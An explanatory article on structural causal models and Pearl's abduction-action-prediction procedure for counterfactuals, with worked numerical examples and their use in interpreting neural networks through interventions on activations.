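# Structural causal models and Pearl's three-step counterfactuals for interventions on neural networks

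## Questions about causes in a neural network

Structural causal models are a mathematical language for cause and effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set it out in *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009), along with a three-step procedure for counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in one observed case if something had been different. Epidemiologists, economists and statisticians use these models to reason about treatments and policies. In the late 2010s, researchers also began using them in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. They apply the models to the network's own computation, where they can change a number partway through and see what happens to the output. They also apply the models to whatever produced the network's inputs, such as the streets, weather and cameras behind a collection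 of photographs.

### What a feed-forward network computes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. In the simplest kind, a feed-forward network, the computation runs in one direction. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit (also called a neuron) in the first layer computes one number, its activation, from this list. The second layer does the same with the activations of the first, and so on up to the last layer, whose activations are the output.

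The rule inside a unit is short. The unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the sum through some fixed function. A common function leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero, so that a unit with two incoming numbers has the activation

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b).$$

With weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5, the inputs 1 and 0.5 give an activation of 2. The inputs 0 and 1 give a sum of −0.5, so the activation is 0.

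Training adjusts the weights and constants over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. After training, the weights and constants no longer change, so the same input always gives the same activations and output. Large networks have billions of weights and some more complicated parts, but each part is still an explicit formula applied to the results of earlier parts.

An image classifier is a network that takes an image and outputs a score for each of several labels, such as "bicycle". A generative model produces new data, such as images, resembling the data it was trained on. Many generative models compute each image from a latent state, a list of numbers that is not part of the image data and represents what varies from one image to the next.

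### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) matches them to seeing, doing and imagining. For example, we can ask all three kinds of question about unit 12 in a middle layer of a classifier that scores street photographs for the presence of a bicycle.

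| Level | A question about unit 12 | What an answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do photographs that give unit 12 a high activation also tend to get a high bicycle score? | Records of ordinary runs |
| Intervention | If someone sets unit 12 to zero on every photograph, how much does the average bicycle score change? | Runs with unit 12 overwritten |
| Counterfactual | This photograph scored 0.9. What would it have scored had unit 12 been zero? | The facts of this one run, and how everything else would have responded |

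Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x from outside, to distinguish it from observing that X equals x. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventional questions as typically about future outcomes, and counterfactual questions as typically about an alternative past for an event that has already occurred.

Evidence from one level does not generally answer questions at the next. Suppose unit 12 and the bicycle score rise and fall together. The later layers might use unit 12 to compute the score. Alternatively, an earlier unit that responds to wheels might drive both, while the later layers give unit 12 a weight of zero. Records of ordinary runs could look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to overwrite unit 12 to tell them apart.

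*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of BERT, a language model. Researchers could identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with better than 97% accuracy using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on another network's activations. That accuracy alone does not establish how much BERT relies on parts of speech to predict words. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested what BERT relies on by removing properties from its activations and measuring how much its word predictions worsened. They found no correlation between how accurately a probe could identify a property and how much the predictions depended on it.

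Observed data can make the worse of two options look better. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe an invented clinic in which every patient has an age score, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment A to patients scoring 0.8 or more and treatment B to everybody else. Under treatment A, a patient recovers if the score is below 0.4. Under treatment B, the cutoff is lower, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment A recovers, because all of them score 0.8 or more, while 37.5% of the patients on treatment B do. Yet if the clinic gave everyone treatment A, 40% would recover, against 30% with treatment B. More records of the same kind would not correct the error and would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

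An experiment would settle the clinic's question, but experiments cannot answer some questions about what would have happened to an individual patient. Suppose that in a large randomised trial, half the patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure every patient who would have stayed ill and prevent recovery in every patient who would have got better. Both explanations predict the same trial results. But if a patient took the drug and recovered, she would have recovered without it only under the first explanation. A bigger trial could not show which explanation is right, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it.

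Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one level almost always leave questions at higher levels open. But they note that anyone who has the mechanisms themselves, as physicists sometimes do, can compute or simulate the answer to any causal question. People who have a copy of a trained network are in this position. To learn what the photograph would have scored with unit 12 at zero, they can run it through the network again with the unit set to zero and read the score. The second run concerns the same case as the first because the photograph and the weights determine everything else.

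Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about language models are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and that overwriting activations does not by itself supply the structural model that a counterfactual needs. This seems too strong for a single activation in a network with no randomness, because the network is the structural model. Their objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept, such as honesty, that a researcher has matched to a group of activations, or when the researcher generalises from a few inputs to all inputs.

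Such overreach may be common. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims with the methods behind them, and about half could be read as asserting more than the method had established. Language models did most of the annotation under human oversight, so the figure is rough. In a typical case, researchers find that changing a component changes the network's behaviour, then call that component "the" circuit for the behaviour, although other components might have had the same effect.

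### How the framework reached interpretability

Pearl's framework builds on older work. In the 1920s, the geneticist Sewall Wright used diagrams of causal paths to separate the effects of heredity and environment on the coats of guinea pigs. In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis analysed causation in terms of what would have happened if the cause had not occurred. Pearl combined diagrams, equations and counterfactuals into one system that people could calculate with.

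Interpretability researchers turned to causal methods after correlations had somewhat disappointed them. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues trace this history in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024). Early networks were small enough for a person to inspect weight by weight. As networks grew, researchers turned to visualisations and then to probes, which scaled well, but the studies lacked consistent baselines and often did not check whether the network used what the probe had found. In 2017 and 2018, a few groups began to alter activations directly, for instance by forcing single units on or off in networks that generate images. The approach spread after 2020, when Vig and colleagues scored neurons and attention heads (the parts that carry information between words) in language models by their causal effects, using measures Pearl had defined.

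*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treated a whole feed-forward network as a structural causal model, with arrows from each layer to the next. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) also uses Pearl's framework, to reason about how one neuron influences another.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to causal analysis. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can measure and change every small part of a network with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. It adds that the low-level causal facts are, in a sense, already known, since the weights and activations account for everything the network does. But a list of a billion weights explains very little to a human reader. Most causal work on networks is therefore a search for a shorter account that a person can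 follow and that still gets the effects of interventions right.

### The network and the source of its images

A causal model can describe either the network's computation, from pixels to score, or the process in the world that produced the pixels. We can read the equations for the network's computation, but nobody has the equations for the process that produced the pixels.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder et al., 2019) includes a diagram that shows both the process that produces an image and the classifier that labels it. Thin arrows lead to the image from things in the scene, such as cars, bicycles and lighting. A thick arrow leads from the image to the classifier's output, marking the step whose mechanism anyone with access to the classifier can examine.

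Causes can even run in opposite directions in the world and in a classifier. Somebody who means to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, so in the world the label causes the pixels, whereas in the classifier the pixels cause the label "7". Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar values, but mostly because they share a cause, the object in the picture. As Chattopadhyay and colleagues observe, a person can paint over one patch of a picture without changing the pixels next to it.

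Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, formalize the separation by using one set of variables for an object's true features and another for the numbers fed to the algorithm. The two sets normally have the same values, but a researcher can change the numbers without changing the object.

Shapley values, a standard way of sharing out credit among inputs, can give credit to an input that a program ignores. Consider a program that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so there is a difference of 1/2 to explain. Calculating Shapley values requires a decision about how to fill in an omitted input. If the analyst fills it in with whatever usually accompanies the other input,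 each input receives 1/4. The second input then receives credit only because it matches the first in the data, not because the program uses it. If the analyst fills in the omitted input regardless of the other, as an intervention would, the first input receives the full 1/2 and the second receives nothing.

Questions about things in the scene are harder, because they need both systems. Goyal and colleagues began with a case where they controlled how the images were made. Each image contained one red or green bar, and the classifier was trained to identify whether it was horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The researchers could measure the effect of colour exactly by redrawing a bar in the other colour and leaving the rest of the image unchanged. With enough training data, the classifier's output was the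 same for both versions, so colour had zero effect. TCAV, a correlation-based method, still gave colour a score of 1.0, the top of its scale.

No such drawing program exists for photographs of real streets. Goyal and colleagues use a trained generative model instead, and they acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to match the true process. If cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photographs, the model may also add cars when someone tries to add only bicycles.

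A single causal model can include both the process that produces a text and the network that reads it. Geiger and colleagues build such a model for a network that predicts star ratings from restaurant reviews. The food, service, noise and ambiance of a meal influence the text, the text sets the activations, and the activations set the predicted rating. But including the network in the model does not improve our understanding of how the meal influences the text.

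Two counterfactuals about one street photograph show the difference. We can find the score the classifier would have given had unit 12 been zero by running it again on the same photograph with that unit set to zero. To find the score it would have given had there been no car in the street, we have to specify what the road behind the car looked like, how the light would have fallen without the car, and whether the bicycle leaning against it would have been there, none of which is in the classifier's weights.

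## Structural causal models and what they assume

A structural causal model (SCM) lists the variables in a system and gives an equation for each one. Three short equations are enough to show how it works:

$$X = U_X, \qquad Z = 2X + U_Z, \qquad Y = Z + X + U_Y.$$

X affects Y directly and through Z. The three U terms stand for everything else that affects X, Z and Y. They are independent of one another, and each has a mean of zero.

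### The parts of a model

Formally, a model has four parts, M = (U, V, F, P(U)):

- **U** is the set of exogenous variables, the outside influences that the model does not explain. Here they are U_X, U_Z and U_Y.
- **V** is the set of endogenous variables, whose values the equations determine. Here they are X, Z and Y.
- **F** is the set of mechanisms, one for each endogenous variable. A mechanism is a function that computes the variable from its parents (the endogenous variables in its equation) and its exogenous variable.
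- **P(U)** is the joint probability distribution of the exogenous variables.

All the randomness comes from P(U). Once the exogenous variables have values, we can solve the equations in order. If U_X = 1, U_Z = −1 and U_Y = 0.5, then X = 1, Z = 1 and Y = 2.5.

The equations describe causation in one direction only, from the right side to the left. We can rearrange the second one into X = (Z − U_Z)/2, but Z still does not cause X. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) uses ":=" instead of "=" to make this clear.

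The model's causal graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its parents. Here the arrows are X → Z, X → Y and Z → Y. The graph shows which variables enter each equation but not how they combine, so many models share the same graph.

### Replacing an equation

The intervention do(X = 2) replaces the equation for X with X = 2 and keeps the other equations and P(U). Then Z = 4 + U_Z, and

$$Y = (4 + U_Z) + 2 + U_Y = 6 + U_Z + U_Y.$$

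Since U_Z and U_Y average zero, the mean of Y under do(X = 2) is 6. X contributes 2 directly and 4 through Z.

The intervention do(Z = 0) leaves the equations for X and Y unchanged. X still equals U_X, so its distribution is the same as before. Y still equals Z + X + U_Y, which is X + U_Y when Z = 0, so raising X by 1 now raises Y by 1 instead of 3. If we also set X = 2, the mean of Y is 2.

Setting a variable can give a different result from observing it. Suppose each exogenous variable has a normal distribution with variance 1. When we observe Z = 5, X averages 2, because a high Z is partly the result of a high X, and Y therefore averages 7. Under do(Z = 5), X averages 0 and Y averages 5. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pressure gauge on an espresso machine. We can learn about the boiler pressure from the reading, but forcing the gauge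 to zero does not lower the pressure.

Observing a value of X and setting X to that value lead to the same predictions about Y, because nothing in the model affects both X and Y. For example, the mean of Y is 6 whether X happens to be 2 or is set to 2.

### Six assumptions

These calculations rest on six assumptions, but not every use of a model needs all of them. In the table, "learning" means estimating a model or its effects from data.

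| Assumption | Interventions | Counterfactuals | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The variables are the right ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The graph is known | Yes | Yes | Some methods infer part of it |
| There are no cycles | Usually, to guarantee one answer | Usually, to guarantee one answer | For most methods |
| Each mechanism can change alone (modularity) | Yes | Yes | When combining data from different settings |
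| The exogenous variables are independent | Not if their joint distribution is known | Not if their joint distribution is known | For most methods |
| Fixing U fixes everything | No | Yes, in Pearl's procedure | No |

A structural causal model requires variables that can meaningfully be set separately. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes a model that fails this requirement, in which an object's coarse colour causes its fine shade. An object can't be red and navy blue at once, so changing its colour from blue to red already changes its shade, and there is no separate effect to measure.

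Variables can also be too coarse. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) gives the example of a cue ball that strikes two adjacent pool balls, each lined up with a different pocket. If the model includes only whether there was a collision, then even when we know there was one, learning that the left ball went in changes the probability that the right one did. Including the cue ball's exact momentum removes this dependence. But Beckers points out that there is no agreed, non-circular test for whether a choice of variables is good enough.

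A model that treats each person separately can fail when people compete. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, describes a competition that selects the ten best participants. Five extra points might get one participant selected, but if everyone gets five extra points, the same ten are selected as before.

**The graph.** Someone who has all the equations can read the graph from them. Someone who has only data may find that several graphs fit. With the normal distributions above, we could reverse the arrow between X and Z and write

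$$Z = U'_Z, \qquad X = 0.4Z + U'_X, \qquad Y = Z + X + U_Y,$$

where U′_Z has variance 5 and U′_X has variance 0.2. This model produces exactly the same distribution of X, Z and Y as the original. But X no longer affects Z, so the mean of Y under do(X = 2) is 2 instead of 6. No quantity of ordinary records could show which model is right, although an experiment that set X could.

Some methods infer parts of a graph by checking which variables are independent of one another. They usually assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure and not from a numerical coincidence. Suppose Z = 2X + U_Z and Y = Z − 2X + U_Y. The two effects of X on Y would cancel, leaving Y = U_Z + U_Y, so X and Y would look unrelated even though X affects Y by two routes. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but Beretta cites work showing that near-cancellations can cause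 more trouble than researchers had assumed when data is limited.

**No cycles.** A heater warms a room, and the room's temperature switches the heater on and off. Loops like this can leave a set of equations without a solution. Suppose Y also affected X, so that X = Y/3 + U_X. Substituting this into the other equations gives

$$Y = Y + 3U_X + U_Z + U_Y,$$

which is impossible unless the last three terms happen to cancel. Weaker feedback, such as X = Y/10 + U_X, still gives exactly one solution, so ruling out cycles is sufficient but not strictly necessary. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models* (2018) explains that models with cycles need an extra assumption, namely that the separate mechanisms are compatible as a whole. Modellers can often avoid the problem by using a separate variable for each moment in time.

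### Modularity and its critics

Modularity means one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. In an example from *Causality in the human niche* (2025), turning a hose on or off affects the ground but not the way rain wets the ground. We relied on modularity when we kept the equation for Z after fixing X. Modularity also lets researchers apply what they learn in one place to another. In Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland may be at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries.

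Systems that adapt can violate modularity. Beretta gives the example of a vaccination programme that aims to eliminate a virus. If the virus evolves resistance to the vaccine, a mechanism that the programme did not target has changed.

The philosopher James Woodward treats modularity as a requirement on how people write models. In a passage quoted in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), he proposes that mechanisms are distinct only if they could, in principle, change independently. On this view, equations that cannot change independently do not describe distinct mechanisms.

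The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that causes often work without modularity. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) attacks the version in which every effect has its own cause, which can change that effect without disturbing the others. Her main example is a toaster in which a lever moves the rack and breaks the electrical circuit when the toast is done. The rack is bolted to the lever, so in an intact toaster nothing can move the rack without moving the lever.

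The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that the complete cause of an effect includes helping conditions, and that different effects rarely share all of these. The bolts might then count as a separate cause of the rack's movement. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes the machine this kind of toaster, so asking how the lever affects the rack already assumes they are in place.

She also imagines a sealed device whose parts work only in a vacuum, so nobody can reach one part without disturbing all of them. If causation always required modularity, either nobody could build such a device or its parts would not affect one another, and neither conclusion seems plausible.

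Experiments do not always need modularity either. A pill delivers medicine, but taking it can also make the patient hopeful, which may help recovery. Researchers usually give the control group a dummy pill, so that hope has about the same effect in both groups, rather than search for a way to give the medicine without raising hopes.

In a 2007 book, Cartwright applied her objection to Pearl's version of modularity, in which an intervention replaces one equation. In a carburettor, the shape of a single chamber affects several equations. Changing one means redesigning the chamber, which changes the others too.

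Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replied that an intervention can overrule an equation without changing the numbers in it. Two falling objects accelerate at g, and nobody can change g for only one of them. But someone can catch one object, which sets its acceleration to zero while the other keeps falling. In the same way, a mechanic could fit a regulator that sets the flow of petrol without altering the chamber.

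Pearl also argued that an intervention can be worth defining even if nobody can carry it out. No law could stop everyone smoking, but the effect of smoking on cancer is still a meaningful quantity, and researchers can sometimes work it out from experiments they can run.

The example of the falling objects seems to answer the carburettor objection. It does not fully answer the case of the sealed device, where a model could predict what would happen if one part changed alone, but no direct experiment could check the prediction. Cartwright's practical worry also has some force, because real policies usually change several things at once, often unexpectedly. Pearl replied that analysts can build up the effect of a complicated policy from simple interventions, but this requires knowing which mechanisms the policy changes.

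### Independent exogenous variables

Independence between the exogenous variables rules out hidden common causes. In the clinic example, the common cause was the patient's age. If age is missing from the records, it becomes an exogenous variable shared by two equations. Park and Lee mark this sharing with a double-headed arrow.

We can create the same problem in the running model by adding U_X to U_Y. The mean of Y among cases where X happens to be 2 is then 8, because U_X also raises Y directly, but the mean under do(X = 2) is still 6. Someone with the equations and the joint distribution of the exogenous variables can calculate the 6, while someone who assumed independence and used only the records would get 8.

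A model is Markovian if it has no cycles and its exogenous variables are independent. Such a model satisfies the causal Markov condition, which means that once we know a variable's parents, we can learn more about it only from the variables it affects, directly or indirectly. Many methods for learning causal graphs depend on this condition.

Philosophers disagree about whether the causal Markov condition follows from the nature of causation. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that it is implicit in the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. After Cartwright criticised this argument, Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged gaps in it and reconstructed it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, maintained that their proof was invalid.

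### Determinism and causal Bayesian networks

A causal Bayesian network has the same kind of graph as an SCM, but it gives probabilities where an SCM gives equations. For each variable, it states how likely each value is, given the values of the parents. For the running model, it would contain

$$P(x, z, y) = P(x)\,P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z).$$

To compute the effect of do(Z = 0), we delete the factor P(z | x) and set z to 0 in the factor for Y. This method gives the same results for interventions as the SCM, including a mean Y of 6 under do(X = 2). The network does not require anything to determine Y exactly.

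Counterfactuals need more information, as the drug trial showed. Let X = 1 mean that a patient takes the drug and Y = 1 that the patient recovers. A causal Bayesian network records only that the probability of recovery is 1/2 with or without the drug. The two explanations of the trial correspond to two SCMs that both fit these numbers, each using a fair coin U_Y that comes up 0 or 1:

| Mechanism for recovery | What the drug does | A patient took the drug and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? |
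|---|---|---|
| Y = U_Y | Nothing | Yes |
| Y = X if U_Y = 1, and Y = 1 − X if U_Y = 0 | Cures half the patients and prevents recovery in the other half | No |

Pearl turns a network into an SCM by adding a response variable for each mechanism. In the drug trial, this variable sorts patients into four types: those who recover only with the drug, those who recover only without it, those who always recover and those who never do. A patient's type and treatment together determine the outcome, but the network does not specify how common each type is.

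Pearl assumes that facts exist that determine each patient's type, even if nobody can observe them. The statistician Philip Dawid rejects this as an unwarranted claim about the world and considers counterfactuals meaningless where no such facts exist.

Beckers argues that Dawid is right about the missing facts, even if the world is deterministic at the finest level. For example, suppose a basic variable has the value 1, 2 or 3, with no finer detail behind these values, and Y copies it. A modeller records only whether the basic variable is 1. If it is not, Y could be 2 or 3, so the modeller adds a second variable to determine which. In an SCM, the two recorded variables must be able to take every combination of values, so the added variable would also split the case where the basic variable is 1 into at least two situations. By assumption, there is only one.

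Beckers argues that real, meaningful variables do not guarantee a deterministic model, although the modeller could choose better ones. Unlike Dawid, he thinks counterfactuals still make sense without determinism. If a model includes every cause and some chance remains, he treats what would have happened under each treatment as a separate chance event. The patient who took the drug and recovered would then have had a 1/2 probability of recovering without it. This answer holds only if the model leaves out no relevant cause. That is hard to establish for a patient but easier, Beckers notes, for systems people have built, such as computer programs.

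## Abduction, action and prediction

Once the exogenous variables have values, a structural causal model determines what would have happened under any intervention. We write Y_x(u) for the value of Y under do(X = x) when the exogenous variables equal u. If we knew u for a particular patient or journey, we could find this value by solving the altered equations. Usually we know only some of the endogenous variables, so we must first infer u from them.

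Pearl's procedure does this in three steps. Let e be the evidence, meaning whatever we observed about the case.

1. **Abduction:** use the evidence to update the distribution of the exogenous variables from P(U) to P(U | e).
2. **Action:** replace the mechanism of X by X = x and leave the other mechanisms alone.
3. **Prediction:** compute Y from the altered equations, using P(U | e) in place of P(U).

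The probability that Y would have been y is the total updated probability of the settings of U that lead to y:

$$P(Y_x = y \mid e) = \sum_{u:\; Y_x(u) = y} P(u \mid e).$$

Predicting the effect of an ordinary intervention requires only the action and prediction steps, using the original P(U). Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, compares abduction to explaining the past, action to bending history as little as possible, and prediction to working out the future from there.

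### A case with one answer

The running model is X = U_X, Z = 2X + U_Z and Y = Z + X + U_Y. In one case, we observe X = 1, Z = 3 and Y = 6. What would Y have been if X had been 2?

For abduction, we solve the equations for the exogenous variables:

$$U_X = 1, \qquad U_Z = 3 - 2 = 1, \qquad U_Y = 6 - 3 - 1 = 2.$$

For action, we replace the first equation with X = 2. Prediction then gives

$$Z = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5, \qquad Y = 5 + 2 + 2 = 9.$$

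Across all cases, the mean of Y under do(X = 2) is 6. The counterfactual value for the observed case is 3 higher because its U_Z and U_Y add up to 3. If each exogenous variable has variance 1, Y has a variance of 2 for a new case under do(X = 2), but no uncertainty remains for the case we observed.

If X had been 1, its actual value, Y would still have been 6. This must hold in any structural causal model, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing.

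For the counterfactual in which Z is 0, the procedure gives X = 1 and Y = 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. X keeps its observed value because Z is not one of its causes. A backtracking counterfactual, which changes the exogenous variables instead of the mechanisms, could give a different X.

After the action step, we no longer require Z to be 3 or Y to be 6, because we have already used those observations to infer U. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences about President Kennedy's assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", because they take it as given that Kennedy was killed. Few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". To judge that sentence, we imagine the situation before the shooting, stop Oswald from firing, and work out what would follow, so Kennedy may survive.

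### Why the exogenous variables carry over

In a counterfactual, U_Z and U_Y stand for whatever is particular to the observed case. *Counterfactuals and Their Applications* (2019), a textbook chapter, treats each setting of U as one individual or situation. For a plot of farmland, U would cover the soil, climate and wildlife.

The chapter's main example is a student named Joe. An after-school programme encourages students to do homework, and both the programme and the homework affect their exam scores. With every quantity in standard deviations above the average, the equation for the score is

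$$\text{score} = 0.7 \times \text{programme} + 0.4 \times \text{homework} + U_Y.$$

Joe has 0.5 for the programme, 1 for homework and 1.5 for the exam, so his U_Y is 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. It combines sleep, talent, luck and anything else that helped him. If he had doubled his homework to 2, his score would have been 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9. The coefficients can come from data on other students, but calculating U_Y requires Joe's own results.

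Doubling Joe's homework leaves his U_Y at 0.75 because nothing in the model affects U_Y. If we changed U_Y, we would be asking about another student, or about Joe on another day. The same chapter describes a driver who takes Sepulveda Boulevard instead of the freeway and arrives after an hour. Timing the freeway tomorrow, or asking another driver to take it, only approximates how long the freeway would have taken this driver that day, because traffic and driving habits vary.

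Whether the relevant facts would have stayed the same depends on how the system works. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, describes a game in which a player wins a dollar by correctly guessing a coin toss. Either guess wins half the time, but if the guess has no influence on the toss, a player who has just won can conclude that the other guess would have lost. If the dealer instead tosses one coin for players who guess heads and another for players who guess tails, the model needs an exogenous variable for each coin. The values of both variables carry over to the counterfactual, but the player has seen only one coin land, so the other guess would have won with probability 1/2. The winning rates are the same in both games, and no one could tell the games apart from a record of guesses and wins.

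### When several possibilities fit the evidence

In the running model and in Joe's case, the evidence fixes every exogenous variable that matters. It also affects only the level of the outcome, since raising X by 1 raises Y by 3 in every case. In medicine, by contrast, a treatment may help one patient and do nothing for another, and a patient's history can be evidence about whether the treatment would help them.

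Suppose that 20% of patients never recover, 50% recover only with treatment, and 30% recover either way. A patient's response type is the exogenous variable for recovery, and it is independent of whether the patient gets treated. The counterfactual question is whether an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with treatment.

| Response type | Share of all patients | Recovers untreated | Recovers if treated | Share after abduction |
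|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never recovers | 0.2 | No | No | 0.2/0.7, about 0.29 |
| Helped | 0.5 | No | Yes | 0.5/0.7, about 0.71 |
| Always recovers | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The patient cannot be someone who always recovers. The other two types made up 0.7 of the population, so we divide their shares by 0.7 so they add up to 1. We then set treatment to "yes". Only patients of the helped type recover, so the probability that this patient would have recovered is about 0.71.

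If the clinic treated everyone, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 of patients would recover. The figure for this patient is lower because she did not recover, so she cannot be of the type that recovers with or without treatment. A treated patient who did not recover must be of the "never recovers" type, so withholding treatment would have made no difference. For a treated patient who did recover, the chance that she would not have recovered without treatment is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

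The calculation starts from the population shares, which assumes that type and treatment are independent. If doctors tended to withhold treatment from patients they expected it not to help, the three shares among untreated patients might instead be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the answer for our patient would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The calculation also assumes that treatment never prevents a recovery. If it sometimes did, recovery rates of 0.8 with treatment and 0.3 without would be consistent with a range of answers.

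Abduction has to use all the evidence, which is easy to get wrong. Pearl imagines that two fair coin flips determine whether a room contains oxygen and whether somebody strikes a match. A fire needs both. If somebody makes sure that a match is struck, the chance of a fire is 1/2. If we instead learn only that there was no fire, three equally likely combinations remain: oxygen without a match, a match without oxygen, and neither. Striking a match would have started a fire only in the first case, so the chance that there would have been a fire if a match had been struck is 1/3.

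Pearl gives 1/3 as the probability that a match would have been sufficient for a fire. But he defines that probability for cases with no fire and no match, while his calculation updates only on the absence of fire. If we also update on the absence of a match, two combinations remain, one of them with oxygen, so the probability is again 1/2. Without a match there would be no fire whether or not oxygen was present, so we learn nothing about the oxygen from the absence of fire.

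In his other version of the example, a single coin decides both oxygen and matches, so they always occur together. The chance of a fire after an intervention to strike a match is still 1/2 on average. But a room with no fire cannot have had any oxygen, so striking a match there would certainly have failed to start one.

### Twin networks

Abduction can be computationally demanding. In a Markovian model, the exogenous variables start out independent, so a computer can store a separate distribution for each. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen point out that the variables may no longer be independent after we update on evidence.

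In the running model, suppose we observe X = 1 and Y = 6 but not Z. We can infer that U_Z + U_Y = 3, but not how the total divides between them. If both terms started with normal distributions of variance 1, each now has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5, and whenever one is higher the other is lower by the same amount. If X had been 2, Y would have been 6 + U_Z + U_Y = 9, however the total divides. Storing the two updated distributions separately and treating them as independent would wrongly give Y a variance of 1.

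A full joint distribution over many variables can be far too large to store. Twenty independent exogenous variables with four possible values each can be described with 60 probabilities, three per variable. If the variables can depend on one another in arbitrary ways, the joint distribution has about 1.1 trillion entries.

In 1994, Alexander Balke and Pearl proposed the twin network, which avoids writing this distribution out by putting the factual and counterfactual cases into one graph. Han, Chen and Darwiche (2022), in *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning*, define the network by duplicating every endogenous variable. Each duplicate's parents are the duplicates of the original's endogenous parents, plus the original's exogenous parents. The exogenous variables are not duplicated because they take the same values in both cases.

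Marking the duplicates with asterisks, the twin network for our question about X = 2 has these equations:

$$X = U_X, \qquad Z = 2X + U_Z, \qquad Y = Z + X + U_Y,$$

$$X^* = 2, \qquad Z^* = 2X^* + U_Z, \qquad Y^* = Z^* + X^* + U_Y.$$

We enter the observations on the unstarred variables and ask for Y\*. Subtracting the upper equations from the lower ones removes U_Z and U_Y and leaves

$$Y^* = Y + 3(X^* - X) = 6 + 3 = 9.$$

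This gives the same answer as before, but we don't have to find U_Z or U_Y. In models where the exogenous variables can't be found by subtraction, we can apply standard Bayesian network algorithms to the combined graph. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013) uses response types as the shared exogenous variables, which works whenever each variable has a limited number of values.

We can also approximate the answer by sampling. For the medical example, a computer draws 1,000 patients at random and runs each through both halves of the network at once, untreated in one half and treated in the other. We keep the roughly 700 who do not recover in the untreated half. About 500 of them recover in the treated half, which gives 0.71 again. Because each draw covers both halves, the computer does not have to store the updated distribution and then sample from it a second time. Vlontzos,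 Kainz and Lee (2022), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, cite a 2019 comparison by Graham, Lee and Perov in which twin networks were faster and used less memory than the three separate steps, both by orders of magnitude.

Counterfactuals can still be hard to compute with twin networks. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) notes that updating a Bayesian network on evidence is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all networks. The running time of standard algorithms grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth, a measure of how densely its variables connect. Han and colleagues studied how much harder counterfactuals are than ordinary questions about the same model, and proved that if the original graph has treewidth w, its twin network has treewidth at most 2w + 1. If each extra unit of treewidth doubles the work, going from 10 to 21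 multiplies the work by about 2,000. That is a large increase, but the total is still only roughly the square of the original work. On randomly generated models, Han and colleagues found that the average gap could be smaller than this worst case.

This result applies only when we know all the equations and the distribution of U. One of their examples is a small electronic circuit that adds two binary digits. One gate produces the sum digit, another produces the carry digit, and either may be faulty. With inputs 1 and 0, the sum digit should be 1, but the circuit outputs 0 for both digits. An engineer could ask whether the circuit would have given the right answer if both inputs had been 1. The condition of each gate is exogenous, so the two halves of the twin network share it, and the wrong sum digit is evidence about the gate that produced it.

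When the equations are unknown, researchers can try to learn them. Vlontzos and colleagues trained neural networks structured as twin networks and tested one on records of real twins. Given the first twin's birth weight, whether that baby survived the first year, and facts about the parents, the network predicted whether the other twin survived. The researchers treated the other twin's outcome as what would have happened to the first twin at a different weight. The network achieved an AUC of 86%, which is the probability that a method gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen baby who died than to one who survived. An earlier method that used the family's background but not the first twin's outcome scored 83%.

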